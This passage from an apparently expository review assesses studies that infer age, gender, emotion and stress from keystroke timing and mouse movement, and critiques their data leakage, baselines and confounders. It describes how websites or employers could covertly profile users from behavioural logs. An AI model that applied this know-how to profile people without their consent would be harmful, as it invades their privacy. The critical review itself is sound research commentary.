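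Their comparison also gives no majority-class baselines, so the lower scores in the table may be little or no better than always guessing the larger group. The two chat studies reached 72% and 98.3%, which shows that a single score from about 50 people is weak evidence. Reviews also disagree on what some studies found. Udandarao and colleagues give 82.8% accuracy for an age model that Buriro and colleagues trained on 150 people typing PINs on a phone, while Tsimperidis and colleagues give 87.9% for the same model.

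*Predicting Age and Gender by Keystroke Dynamics and Mouse Patterns* (Pentel, 2017) had a much larger sample, 1,519 people, and a more modest result. Its typing models reached an F-measure of 0.73, which later reviews list as 73% accuracy. Mouse data predicted gender far better than typing data did. Earl and colleagues put the mouse result at 94%, but their own results, from recording both keyboard and mouse, were much lower. In a second study, with more than 7,000 people and about 320 keystrokes from each, Pentel assigned people to one of six age groups with 61.6% accuracy, against about 17% for random guessing.

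### Tests on people the model has not seen

In *Could We Distinguish Child Users from Adults Using Keystroke Dynamics?*, Uzun, Bicakci and Uzunay (2015) kept each person's samples together. They recruited 50 children aged 10 to 14 and 50 adults aged 18 to 49, with equal numbers of each sex, and gave everyone the same keyboard. Each person typed the Turkish phrase "Mercan Otu" (coral grass) and a ten-character password five times each.

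The best classifier for the Turkish phrase had an equal error rate of 8.8%, so it mistook about one in eleven adult samples for a child's and the same share of child samples for an adult's. Guessing would give 50%. Almost all of the classifier's accuracy came from typing speed. A rule that used only the total time to type the phrase had an error rate of 10.4%.

The children also had less computer experience than the adults. Nineteen of them had used computers for less than a year, compared with none of the adults, and 34 used a computer for less than an hour a day, compared with two adults. The model may therefore have been measuring experience more than age, and might misclassify a 12-year-old who types every day or an adult who is new to keyboards. Uzun and colleagues also left out everyone aged 15 to 17, the group that would be hardest to classify and that matters most to a website with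 a minimum age of 16 or 18.

Twenty adults then tried to type like primary school pupils. Most slowed down, and some used one or two fingers. Even after the researchers added examples of this imitation to the training data, the best classifier misclassified 28% of the imitations as children's typing. Its equal error rate for everyone else rose to 15.7%.

Adults of different ages are harder to tell apart. Earl and colleagues recorded each of their 240 volunteers once, so nobody could appear in both the training and test data. The volunteers copied a passage from *Dracula* and described the plot of their favourite film. From typing alone, the best model assigned people to one of six age groups with 23.9% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. For gender, the best accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. These were the best results from 18 combinations of classifier settings and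 feature counts, so the true accuracy is probably a little lower.

Udandarao and colleagues reported much better results for gender. They had 72 men and 45 women copy two sentences and answer questions on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. They trained their models on data from 70% of the people and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy was 86.0% for desktop typing and 93.0% for all three devices combined. Always guessing "man" would be correct for about 62% of the whole sample.

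Most of the gender accuracies match a test set of 43 people (93.0% is 40 out of 43), but the researchers held out only 35. To balance the classes, they had added synthetic records for women, made by blending real women's data, and some of these apparently ended up in the test data. If the researchers added them before dividing the sample, a synthetic record in the test data could be a blend of real women's data from the training set, and the test would no longer be subject-disjoint. The 93.0% was also the highest of 80 results from ten models and eight combinations of device and text, and the lowest was 53.5%.

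The same study's models predicted age to within 2.04 years on desktop computers and 1.77 years on phones. But the volunteers were all between 19 and 35, with a standard deviation of 3.1 years. If their ages followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone would be off by about 2.5 years, so the models improved on that guess by less than nine months.

### Larger collections

The strongest recent result for age comes from the Korean phone study. Volunteers used a keyboard app in daily life for an average of 25 weeks, producing about 2.6 million typing sessions. The researchers kept each person's data together when they divided the sample. Their best model estimated age to within 3.69 years on average and accounted for 71% of the variation in age (R² = 0.71). A simple model that accounted for almost none of the variation was off by 6.43 years on average. An adjustment that made the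 best model's estimates for the same person more consistent from week to week reduced its error to 3.60 years.

Nearly all of this came from speed. A model with only the speed features was off by 3.70 years, and one with only counts, such as the number of key presses and typing sessions, was off by 6.33. The main weakness is that only 52 of the volunteers were 30 or over, and more typing from each of them would not show how other people of that age type. The researchers also used cross-validation results to choose the model's settings and describe no separate final test, so the reported error may be smaller than the error for new people. Phone typing is a different skill from desktop typing, so the result may not carry over.

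The largest collection of desktop typing data comes from the typing test that Dhakal and colleagues analysed. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) combined it with a similar phone collection for a public competition, using data from over 185,000 people. The task was to decide whether two samples came from the same typist, and the organisers tested the systems on people who weren't in the training data. The best system had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards.

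The competition's organisers checked whether the systems scored strangers as more alike when they shared an age group or gender, though no system had to predict either. The best system's scores between strangers varied only slightly, by 4.0% with age and 3.0% with gender on the organisers' measure. For another system, the figures were 21.0% and 16.3% on desktop keyboards and about 43% for both on phones. Stragapede and colleagues suggest that this system's design or score scaling might explain the higher figures. They conclude that typing reveals much less about such traits than a face does, and call it "privacy-friendly".

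That conclusion may be too reassuring, because these systems were trained to recognise individuals. A model trained to predict age or gender could extract more about those traits from the same keystrokes, as Khan and colleagues did when they predicted gender from the output of login models. The competition's desktop training data also includes the age and gender of 115,120 people, so anyone building such a model has a large labelled sample to start from.

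### Fixed and free text

When everyone types the same phrase, an analyst can compare the same keys in the same order. Uzun and colleagues used only the 31 timings from each attempt at a ten-character phrase. Their best error rate was lower for the ordinary Turkish words (8.8%) than for the password (11.6%), perhaps because people kept looking up at the screen to copy the password. A website can sometimes get a fixed phrase without asking visitors to type one, since many of them enter the same email domain or search for the same product.

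Free text is harder to analyse than fixed text because two people may type few of the same key pairs, and many intervals include a pause for thought. An analyst therefore needs more keystrokes, but everyday computer use supplies plenty. The competition data falls between fixed and free text, because people read, memorised and then typed sentences that differed from person to person.

Udandarao and colleagues compared fixed and free text from the same people. Their highest accuracy in inferring gender was 93.0% for free text and 88.4% for fixed text, but with 43 test cases, the difference is only two correct answers (40 against 38). On desktop keyboards, both reached 86.0%. These results give no good reason to think that free text protects people.

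### Whether the letters do some of the work

A model that uses the timing of particular keys can also use information about what people write. If a volunteer never types a certain pair of letters and the program fills in the missing timing with zero, that feature partly records the volunteer's vocabulary. Average timings can also depend on word choice. People type "th" quickly in a familiar word like "the", so someone who writes "the" often may have a shorter average for that pair than someone who mostly types names.

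The Tsimperidis features may be open to this problem, although the researchers describe them as independent of language. The three keys in their sample log, N, A and I, spell the Greek word for "yes", which suggests that at least some volunteers wrote in Greek. One of the 15 most informative features for age was the interval between W and the space bar. On a Greek keyboard, W types ς, the form of the letter sigma that ends a word, so this feature may well measure how people finish Greek words. The risk is greater for gender, because a man writing in Greek ends many adjectives about himself in ς and a woman doesn't. Data on how often people used that key would therefore give a model a clue unrelated to rhythm. The top 15 features for age also included the dwell time of the right arrow key, which depends on how far someone wants to move through the text.

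Plank found that typing patterns were better than text for identifying authors but worse for predicting age and gender. Combining typing patterns and text gave the best predictions of both traits. A model that uses letters as well as times should therefore do better than one that uses only times, and some free-text results attributed to rhythm may be partly due to content.

But content doesn't explain all of these results. In the study of children and adults, everyone typed the same phrases, so the model could use only timing to tell them apart. The Korean keyboard app recorded whether a key was a Korean letter, an English letter, a special character or delete, but not which letter it was. The model still estimated age to within four years, so deleting the letters from a log would not have prevented the inference.

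## Inferring age and gender from mouse movement

A mouse log contains no typed text, so any clue to age or gender has to come from where the cursor goes and how it moves. In laboratory tasks, older adults move a mouse much more slowly than young adults, while differences between men and women are smaller and less consistent. On ordinary web pages, models tested on people who weren't in the training data identified which of two age groups a person belonged to about two-thirds of the time, and were slightly less accurate on gender.

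### How aiming changes with age

Moving a cursor to a button usually takes one fast movement followed by some smaller ones, which researchers call submovements. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, people moved a mouse to a target and clicked on it. Older adults took 954 ms on average to reach the target, and young adults took 590 ms. The older adults' top speed was 1,748 px/s, compared with 3,290 px/s for the young adults. If the times in each group followed a bell curve, the study's statistics imply that a random older adult was slower than a random young adult about 99% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.99.

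People who used a mouse more each day moved it faster, but a large age gap remained after the researchers allowed for this. As with typing, comparing different people at one time can't separate the effect of ageing from that of having learned to use a mouse late in life.

Older people also make more submovements. Kornatz, Poston and Stelmach (2021), in *Age and Not the Preferred Limb Influences the Kinematic Structure*, compared 12 young and 12 older people who pointed at a target with their right and left arms. The older group moved more slowly, made extra submovements more often and had relatively shorter first movements.

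Fradet, Lee and Dounskaia (2008), in *Origins of submovements in movements of elderly adults*, argue that older people make extra submovements mostly because they move slowly. The traditional explanation is that older people are slower because their first movement falls short and the corrections take extra time. In one of the study's tasks, people only had to cross the target and stop somewhere beyond it. The researchers counted submovements only after the crossing, when there was no longer a target to hit. *Submovements in manual tracking* offers some support for their view. In a tracking task, older and younger people made submovements at the same rate, although the older people made larger errors. The researchers suggest that older people make more submovements in pointing tasks because their movements last longer.

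The number of corrections may therefore add little to a model that already includes the duration of the movement. This makes coarse logs more useful than they look. A log with one position every 150 ms misses most corrections, but an analyst can still use it to tell how long someone took to reach a button.

### Smaller differences between men and women

*Analysis of Targeted Mouse Movements for Gender Classification* (Van Balen, Wang and Ball, 2017) reviews the evidence on gender. In one study, people moved between two target plates, and men reached higher top speeds but made larger errors. In another, by Rohr, people pointed at targets with a mouse. As the targets became harder to hit, men became less accurate, while women kept their accuracy but took longer to slow down.

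Van Balen and colleagues offer physical explanations, such as men's longer arms and differences in how men and women hold a mouse. The evidence on grip is inconsistent. One study they cite found that women bent their wrists further towards the little finger, and another found that men did. Rohr's result could also reflect a choice between speed and accuracy, and that choice might change if everyone were told to hurry.

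These differences are small in the same team's data. In *A Behavioral Biometrics Based Approach to Online Gender Classification*, Van Balen, Ball and Wang had 45 men and 49 women each make 256 aimed movements with the same mouse at the same table. They tested 21 measures for effects of gender, distance, target size and direction. Gender on its own had a significant effect on only two, reaction time and how long people held the button down. It had no significant effect on movement time, top speed or overall error, either alone or in combination with the type of target.

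The researchers ran 168 tests that involved gender, including tests of gender combined with other factors such as target size, and ten were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would be significant by chance. Some of the ten effects may be real, but this experiment is weak evidence for any particular one.

### The search page experiment

Leiva and colleagues tested whether they could infer age and gender from a few seconds of ordinary browsing. For the gift-choosing task described earlier, they copied Google's results pages for popular shopping queries and gave each worker one page at random. Each worker earned 20 cents, and half finished the task within about 22 seconds.

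The experiment used 1,467 sessions, about half of those the team recorded. *The Attentive Cursor Dataset* (Leiva and Arapakis, 2020) describes 2,909 sessions with at least one mouse movement. Nearly all the workers gave their age and gender, so most of the other sessions must have been left out because they had too few cursor positions, roughly ten or fewer. An analyst using this method on a similar page would therefore have too little data for about half of the visitors. The sessions in the experiment had 25 positions on average, or just under four seconds of movement.

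The model was a small recurrent network, a type of neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each step of the input consists of the cursor's horizontal position, its vertical position and a time offset. All the inputs have to be the same length, so Leiva and colleagues padded each session to 100 steps. For an average session, three quarters of the input is padding.

The main layer is a gated recurrent unit, which keeps a running memory of the sequence as a list of 64 numbers. At each step, it calculates a candidate for each number and a gate *z* between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the old value to replace:

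new value = (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × candidate.

If the old value is 0.2, the candidate is 0.8 and *z* is 0.25, the new value is 0.35. A second gate sets how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. Training adjusts the weights that produce the gates and candidates, so the memory can retain a fast movement from the start of a session and change very little during a later pause.

The layer also processes the sequence from the last position to the first, so it can use what happened later to interpret an earlier movement. The next layer, dropout, sets a random quarter of the values to zero during training, which stops the model from relying on a few of them. The output layer combines the values into a weighted sum *s* and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60. Scores above 0.5 mean "young" in the age model and "male" in the gender model, because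 those were the larger groups.

If the layer has 64 units in each direction, the network has about 26,000 adjustable weights, far more than the roughly 1,320 sessions in the training data. It could easily memorise those sessions, so Leiva and colleagues stopped training when 40 passes through the data brought no improvement. The model can be written in five lines of Python, and they present that simplicity as part of the risk.

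The network had an AUC of 0.712 for age (18–35 versus 36–66) and 0.650 for gender. The random forest, which combines many decision trees and used the 52 hand-made features, reached only 0.528 and 0.489. One likely reason for the gap is that averages and maximums discard the order of events, and measures such as acceleration are unreliable at 150 ms intervals. Another is that the network's raw input contains clues that have little to do with movement. The coordinates show which part of the page someone visited, and the amount of padding shows how long the session lasted. Leiva and colleagues didn't test how much of the network's accuracy came from these clues.

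### How certain the results are

The test data contained only 147 people. If they had the same mix of ages and genders as the full collection, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 0.63 to 0.80 for the age AUC and 0.56 to 0.74 for gender. Both ranges exclude 0.5, so the network very probably performed better than chance. But they overlap so much that the experiment can't establish that age is easier to infer than gender. The ranges also don't account for how the results might vary with different training data, because Leiva and colleagues describe only one division into training and test sets.

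The accuracy figures are less impressive than the AUCs. Leiva and colleagues' weighted recall, which equals accuracy, amounts to 99 correct answers out of 147 for age and 95 for gender. In the full collection, 62% of the workers were 35 or under and 59% were men. With that mix, always answering "young" would be right for about 91 of the 147 people and always answering "male" for about 87, so the network got about eight more right in each case.

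A search engine has better evidence of a person's age and gender than cursor movements. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* mentions that Microsoft's Bing already estimated both from people's queries and the results they clicked on, with about 80% accuracy for each. Cursor data would matter more to a company that can't see what people search for.

### Other tests on unseen people

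*Estimating Gender and Age of Web Page Visitors* (Krátky and Chudá, 2016) used data from customers of a large Slovak online shop. Over six days, the shop's script recorded 1,494 people with known ages and genders as they viewed 42,411 pages. Krátky and Chudá trained their models on 318 people from the first part of the data and tested the models on 152 others. They calculated features such as speed, curvature, straightness and the length of pauses for each page, and combined the predictions from several pages by majority vote.

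Krátky and Chudá's models could infer very little from a single page, with an F-measure of 0.54 for gender and 0.60 for age, where the age groups were divided at 33. These scores are not far above those of Leiva and colleagues' random forest, which also used hand-made features from a single page. After ten pages, Krátky and Chudá's models were right about 60% of the time for gender and 67% for age. A typical customer viewed 18 pages, so a shop would often have enough data to reach this accuracy.

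Leiva and colleagues describe the results as overly optimistic because the shop's customer details were unverified. Krátky and Chudá wrote only that their results might be biased. Random mistakes in the labels would normally make a model seem less accurate than it is, because some correct answers would count as wrong. Leiva and colleagues' own labels were also self-reported, although they recruited experienced workers and used test questions to screen out careless ones.

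Krátky and Chudá had more success with groups. They repeatedly drew 61 visitors at random and had the model predict the group's majority age category and gender. It was right 90% of the time for age and 70% for gender. Individual errors partly cancel out in a count. Suppose 40 of the 61 visitors are younger and the model is right 67% of the time for both age groups. On average it will label about 34 people "younger", and it will get the majority right in about 81% of such samples, even though it misclassifies about 20 individuals each time. The paper doesn't say how evenly the ages were mixed, so an uneven mix may explain part of the 90% accuracy. Still, a site could learn the rough makeup of its audience from a model that is unreliable for any one visitor.

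Van Balen and colleagues had the most controlled data. They expected a person's average speed or error to hide gender differences that appear only with certain targets, so for each participant and each measure they fitted an equation such as

top speed = *a* + *b* × target size + *c* × vertical distance + *d* × horizontal distance.

For each of the 21 measures, four coefficients described how a participant adapted to different targets. This gave each participant 84 coefficients, and the researchers selected those that best predicted gender.

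The resulting model predicted gender correctly for 89.4% of the 94 people, and for 100% after the researchers removed five outliers. Both figures come from testing the model on the same people whose data was used to build it. When the researchers instead built a model from 65 people, it was right for 87.7% of those 65 but only 21 of the other 29 (72.4%). It was right for 13 of the 15 women in that test group but only 8 of the 14 men. Removing the outliers from the training data raised the number of correct predictions in the test group to 22, but the researchers had identified those outliers with a model fitted to everyone, including the test group.

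The table compares the three studies. The ranges reflect only the number of people in each test.

| Study | Trait | People tested | Correct | 95% range | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiva and colleagues | Age | 147 | 67% | 59–74% | About 62% |
| Leiva and colleagues | Gender | 147 | 65% | 57–72% | About 59% |
| Krátky and Chudá, ten pages | Age | 152 | 67% | 59–74% | About 50% |
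| Krátky and Chudá, ten pages | Gender | 152 | 60% | 52–67% | 50% |
| Van Balen and colleagues | Gender | 29 | 72% | 54–85% | 52% |

Mouse data also added little to typing data in the study by Earl and colleagues, raising accuracy for six age groups by less than four percentage points.

These results are far below the near-perfect separation of young and older adults in the laboratory. The laboratory study compared two distinct age groups doing the same task. The web studies put people aged 35 and 36, or 32 and 34, in different groups, although there is no reason to expect their hand movements to differ. The web studies also had far less control over what people were trying to do.

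### Higher scores from weaker tests

Yamauchi and colleagues reported better results for gender, using mouse data from people who watched short film clips and then did a perception task. Leiva and colleagues object that samples from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. They also doubt that the task resembles anything people normally do online. They suspect a similar overlap in Pentel's mouse results, for which Pentel gave no AUC.

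The random forest's failure in the later study doesn't prove that leaks between training and test data explain the earlier scores. The later study also used a different task and may have recorded the cursor position too infrequently for the features to work. A fairer check would be to repeat the analysis on the original data, with all of each person's samples in either the training set or the test set.

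Kolakowska and colleagues recorded the keyboard and mouse activity of 42 people during everyday browsing. *Integrating user demographic parameters for mouse behavioral biometric-based assessment fraud detection* (Subash, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the study's tests held back one sample from each user, so the model was tested on people whose data it had been trained on. The sample was also mostly male, so always guessing "man" would have been correct for 33 of the 42 people.

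The same problem probably explains a recent result on online exams. In *AgeGen Bio Track*, Subash, Song and colleagues wanted to detect when someone else was sitting a student's exam. They collected mouse data from 20 students at a college in Bengaluru, who answered multiple-choice questions, clicked on moving targets, dragged pictures of animals into boxes and matched flags. They cut the data into short segments, trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest. The best model was right about 81% of the time for age and 80% for gender.

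The age groups were 18–22 and 23–27. Nothing in the research on ageing suggests that people's aim changes enough in five years to produce 81% accuracy. The paper doesn't describe keeping all of a student's segments in either the training set or the test set, and with only 20 students, a model could do well by recognising individuals.

The results for different segment lengths also point to a leak. Before the researchers narrowed down the features, the model's accuracy for age was 76.6% with segments of three mouse movements, 59.9% with five and 54.3% with ten. For gender, it was 75.8%, 50.6% and 52.5%. Real differences between groups should be easier to detect in longer segments, which contain more of a person's movement. But shorter segments produce more near-duplicates, because two segments from the same sweep of the mouse can end up on opposite sides of the split.

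The final feature set included the average, lowest and highest values of both the coordinates and the timestamp. If the timestamps were clock times, a model could learn, for example, that all the data recorded in a particular 15-minute period came from a 19-year-old woman.

Subash and colleagues then built an identity check that compares the predicted student with the predicted age group and gender. They acknowledge they haven't tested it on larger outside datasets or on a real education platform.

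### Equipment, page layout and task

The type of pointing device is an obvious possible confounder, because people often lift and reposition a finger on a touchpad where they would make one sweep with a mouse. Leiva and Arapakis told their workers to use a mouse, but don't report checking that everyone did. Kolakowska and colleagues' volunteers used mice, touchpads and pointing sticks, so if men and women favoured different devices, a model could have detected the device rather than gender.

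Pointer speed settings can also distort age predictions, because they change how fast the cursor moves for the same hand movement and a website can't see them. An older person might choose a slower pointer because it is easier to control. A model would then predict age partly from the setting, and would overestimate the age of a young designer who had slowed the pointer for precise work.

Screen size could strongly affect a model that uses raw coordinates, because a cursor can reach positions in a wide window that don't exist in a narrow one. Leiva and colleagues' workers lived in several countries, including 1,755 in the United States and 251 in Venezuela in the full collection. If workers in one country were younger and had smaller screens, the network could have learned to infer age from screen size. The published data include the size of each worker's browser window, so another researcher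 could test this by trying to predict age from window size alone.

Page layout affects movement more reliably than gender does. In Van Balen and colleagues' tests, the target's direction significantly affected all 21 measures and its distance affected 17, while gender alone affected two. Moving a "buy" button to the other side of the page could therefore change a visitor's measurements more than any difference between men and women. Leiva and colleagues reduced this risk by assigning pages at random, so older workers didn't systematically get different layouts. But they couldn't control which result each person chose, so the coordinates would also reflect a preference for the first link or for a picture further down.

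The meaning of a pause in a mouse log depends on the user's task. Someone comparing prices pauses to read, while someone clicking on targets in an experiment doesn't. Krátky and Chudá expected that a model might need retraining for each kind of website. Retraining would be hardest for a company that supplies tracking scripts to many sites, because it would need labelled data from each kind.

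## Inferring emotion and stress

A model of emotion has to detect changes in the same person from hour to hour, which are often smaller than the differences between people. In laboratory experiments, some models have estimated stress from typing and mouse movements moderately well. Three studies that followed people through weeks of ordinary computer use found much weaker links. In the largest of them, adding mouse data did not improve a prediction based only on who the person was.

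### Two routes from feeling to movement

Clicking a button takes planning and muscle control, and emotion could affect either. Freihaut and Göritz (2024), in *Show me how you use your mouse*, describe emotion acting through attention and through the muscles. Emotion can interfere with the attention and working memory people need to plan and correct a movement. A worker who keeps thinking about a deadline might click the wrong button or stop halfway through a word.

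Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* that stress affects the muscles by increasing "neuromotor noise", the random variation in the signals that control movement. With more noise, a fast hand movement strays from its path and needs more corrections, though the person can stay accurate by slowing down. Stress should therefore make it harder to move the mouse both quickly and accurately.

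The theory doesn't predict which of these a stressed person will do, and the evidence is inconsistent. ETH Zurich's press release *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click* describes an experiment in which stressed people moved the pointer more often, less precisely and over longer distances, while relaxed people took more time. But Leppich, Bieber and colleagues (2023), in *DUX*, cite three experiments by Hibbeln and colleagues in which negative emotions were associated with longer but slower movements. A model that treats speed as a sign of stress would misjudge anyone who slows down when stressed.

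Neither route is specific to stress. Caffeine, tiredness or a difficult spreadsheet could also affect someone's attention or the steadiness of their hand.

### How researchers label emotions

Researchers can check a predicted age against a date of birth, but they have no comparable record of how someone felt at a given moment. So they usually induce an emotion, ask people how they feel, or measure the body's response.

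Inducing an emotion lets researchers control who should feel it and when. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021) had 994 people do mouse tasks on their own computers. Before each task, everyone had to count squares among similar shapes. The researchers gave the high-stress group two and a half times as many squares to count and told this group that the tasks measured intelligence. On a scale from 0 to 4, the high-stress group's average rating of its own stress was 1.03, only slightly above the low-stress group's 0.89. The label "high stress" was therefore a poor guide to how stressed a given person felt.

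A stronger intervention can change the task as well as participants' mood. If an experimenter stresses participants by sending them messages while they work, they have to move the mouse to deal with the messages, so a model may detect the interruptions instead of the stress.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually find out how people feel by asking them. This depends on people noticing their feelings and answering honestly, and an employee may have reasons not to admit to stress on a work computer. The question also interrupts what they were doing. Freihaut and Göritz warn that people may skip the question when they are upset, which would leave out the moments needed to train a model.

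Physiological sensors avoid these problems, but a fast heartbeat can also come from excitement or climbing stairs. *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* (Mazza, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures while students ran a simulated rescue from a burning oil rig. Each round lasted ten, eight or six minutes, depending on the student's group, and the two groups with less time also heard a distracting conversation. Using data from 71 students, the researchers trained models to predict each student's group and tested them on students whose data was not used in training.

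| Data | F-measure (guessing: 0.33) |
|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.45 |
| Heart, skin and movement sensors | 0.34 |
| Facial movements | 0.32 |
| Mouse clicks | 0.30 |

Only the self-reports did better than chance, and even they scored fairly low, perhaps because some students stayed calm in the hardest condition. The mouse data included only clicks, so the result doesn't rule out signs of stress in the cursor's path. The clicks predicted how well students performed in the simulation, with a correlation of 0.20, while self-reported stress didn't. This suggests the clicks reflected what the students were doing more than how they felt.

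Self-reports and physiological measurements can disagree even when both are accurate, because feeling stressed and having a fast heartbeat are different things. A model's accuracy therefore applies only to the kind of label the researchers used.

### Laboratory results

The experiment at ETH Zurich tried to reproduce a normal office. Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, in *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023), recorded 90 people as they planned appointments and analysed data. Some worked undisturbed. The others also had a job interview, and half of those received repeated chat messages. The researchers asked everyone several times how they felt and trained models to sort the answers into three levels.

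The best models using keyboard and mouse data had an F-measure of 0.625 for stress, 0.631 for arousal and 0.775 for valence. Guessing would score about 0.33 if the three levels of each were equally common. People tend to report feeling fairly positive, so the valence levels may have been uneven, which could explain part of the higher score for valence. If the ten-fold cross-validation put data from the same person in both the training and test sets, a model could also have gained accuracy by recognising people who were usually stressed.

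Keyboard and mouse data predicted stress better than heart rate variability did. ETH Zurich suggests this may be partly because everyone, including the comparison group, had to work. In earlier experiments, the comparison group often relaxed, which made the difference in heart rate larger. The result may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to detect stress from heart data when everyone is busy.

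The chat messages that interrupted one group in the ETH Zurich study are a possible confounder. ETH Zurich reports that stressed people made many short pauses while typing and moved the mouse more often. People who keep stopping to read messages would do the same even if they felt calm. Because the interrupted group had more reason to feel stressed, a model could predict self-reported stress partly by detecting interruptions.

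Studies of typing alone have also found links with emotion. Leppich and colleagues describe work by Khanna and Sasikumar in which people tended to type more slowly when they reported negative emotions and faster when they reported positive ones. Kołakowska trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each emotion. These worked best for fear and anger and worst for surprise and disgust.

Results for depression vary widely. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review, describes one study in which people with more severe depression left longer gaps between keystrokes, and another in which people in more distress left slightly shorter gaps (a correlation of −0.07). Yet three studies that combined several typing measures reported AUCs of 0.89 to 0.98. Depression often lasts for months, so in the data it is more like a trait than a passing mood, and high scores could again come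 from models recognising individual patients.

Freihaut and colleagues found almost no effect of stress on mouse use in an experiment with 994 people, who clicked on circles, dragged objects, moved a slider and followed a moving target. Only one of 59 statistical tests on measures such as speed and directness remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The best of 24 models assigned people to the right stress group 59% of the time, compared with about 52% for always guessing the larger group. No model predicted people's own ratings of valence or arousal better than the average rating.

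The sample was large enough to detect a modest effect, but the groups differed little in stress. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mouse log doesn't reveal mild stress during simple tasks, but much weaker evidence about stronger stress, such as after an argument with a manager.

### A reported accuracy of 90%

Yang, Moevus and Lévesque (2025), in *Emotion Detection on User Front-Facing App Interfaces for Enhanced Schedule Optimization*, reported about 90% accuracy in detecting emotions from mouse activity. They wanted to build a calendar that would suggest a break when its user was stressed. Their data came from DUX, a public dataset that Leppich and colleagues recorded in a laboratory in Nuremberg.

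For the DUX dataset, 50 people filled in a travel expense form that they believed they were there to test. For 39 of them, the form contained three deliberate irritations: a confusing message, a time field that required seconds, and a fake system error that erased what they had just written. Software scored their facial expressions, captured by webcam, for emotions such as joy, anger and confusion. The dataset includes 46 usable sessions, 36 of them with the irritations.

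Leppich and colleagues decided they couldn't rely on the software's scores. Such programs generally learn from actors, whose expressions are stronger than those of someone filling in a form. The software sometimes scored a smile of disbelief at the system error as joy, and some scores contradicted what participants said in interviews afterwards. Three people therefore labelled the emotions in the recordings by hand.

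Yang and colleagues used the software's scores anyway. For each event in the log, they treated the emotion with the highest of the 12 scores as the correct answer. For a mouse movement, their input was the cursor's horizontal and vertical position. For a click, they added which mouse button was used. For a keyboard event, they used the key, any modifier such as Shift, and whether the key was repeating.

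None of this data included the time, so the models couldn't use speed, dwell time or flight time. They used the cursor's position or the key the person had used to classify the expression that the software had assigned to a face at a single instant. This is very different from detecting stress in how someone moves or types.

The best models were right 87% of the time for mouse movements and 94% for clicks, probably because they memorised positions on the screen. A cursor can stay near one field for several seconds while the person's face barely changes, which produces many almost identical records with the same label. The paper doesn't describe keeping each person's events, or even neighbouring events, together when dividing the data, so similar records may have been in both the training and test sets. A random forest, which can memorise small areas of the screen, scored 87% on movements,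 while logistic regression, which can't, scored 24%.

The researchers also added synthetic records to balance the number of records for each emotion. As in the gender study by Udandarao and colleagues, this could have put blends of training records in the test data.

The keyboard results are another reason for doubt. The best accuracy was 96% for key releases but only 53% for key presses. A release involves the same key as its press and typically follows within about a tenth of a second, when the expression has barely changed, so a real link with emotion should appear in both. Yang and colleagues suggest that the key-press data may have been of poor quality.

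A fairer test with the same dataset would use the hand-assigned labels, train a model on 30 of the 36 people who saw the irritations, and test it on the other six. It would then compare the result with always guessing the most common emotion.

### Seven weeks in an office

Banholzer and colleagues studied stress among employees at a large European technology company. They invited 496 employees, and 70 supplied usable data over seven weeks. Twice a day, a program recorded their mouse movements for 30 minutes and then prompted them to rate their valence and arousal from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a response as stress if valence was below 4 and arousal above 4, which was the case for 185 of the 1,829 recordings (10.1%).

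They defined accuracy as the proportion of mouse events in which the cursor kept moving in the same direction. Their model of stress was

log-odds of stress = personal level + β₁ × speed + β₂ × accuracy + β₃ × speed × accuracy.

Speed and accuracy are measured relative to their averages, so below-average values are negative. Their product is negative when someone is fast and inaccurate or slow and accurate. A negative β₃ means that stress is more likely in both cases, as the theory of neuromotor noise predicts.

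Speed and accuracy had no clear effect on their own, but their interaction did (β₃ = −0.32, 95% range −0.58 to −0.08). Banholzer and colleagues calculate that being one standard deviation faster and one standard deviation less accurate, or the reverse, multiplied the odds of stress by 1.53. For someone who reports stress 10% of the time, that would raise the chance to about 15%.

The finding is somewhat fragile. Leaving out two people with unusually inaccurate movements reduced the estimate to −0.22, with a range that only just excluded zero. The researchers found no significant link when they replaced their definition of stress with the valence rating, the arousal rating or a whole-number score based on both. They also acknowledge that hard tasks may cause both stress and different mouse movements. For example, an employee might move the mouse slowly and carefully because a drawing requires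 it.

Banholzer and colleagues concluded that the mouse could be used to infer work stress, but they hadn't tested any predictions. A real association can still be useless for prediction. Always answering "not stressed" would have been right for 90% of the recordings, and "not stressed" is still the best guess when the chance of stress is 15%. Freihaut and Göritz later reanalysed the published data and couldn't reliably predict stress in recordings left out of the model's training data.

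The researchers published their processed data but not the raw recordings. They feared that someone could identify participants by their mouse movements, or recover passwords that people had entered by clicking on an on-screen keyboard.

### A baseline that knows only the person

In the largest of the field studies, Freihaut and Göritz had 179 people install a program that collected data once an hour for two weeks, whenever the computer was in use. Each time, it recorded five minutes of ordinary mouse movement, asked the person to click on seven circles, and then asked them to rate their valence and arousal from 0 to 100. This produced 10,760 sets of measurements.

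Differences between people's averages accounted for 56% of the variation in arousal and 64% in valence, more than each person's changes from hour to hour. A model can therefore appear to detect mood when it only distinguishes usually cheerful people from others.

Suppose Anna rates her mood at 80 one day and 90 the next, while Ben rates his at 30 and 40. A model that always predicts each person's own average would answer 85 for Anna and 35 for Ben. R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, compares its squared errors with those from predicting the overall average, which is 60 here:

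R² = 1 − (5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) / (20² + 30² + 30² + 20²) = 1 − 100/2,600 = 0.96.

A model given only a person's identity can appear to predict emotion very well, even though it cannot detect whether that person feels better today than yesterday. A model given only mouse data could get a similar result by recognising people from the way they move the mouse. Researchers therefore need to compare an emotion model with an identity-only model whenever the same people are in the training and test data.

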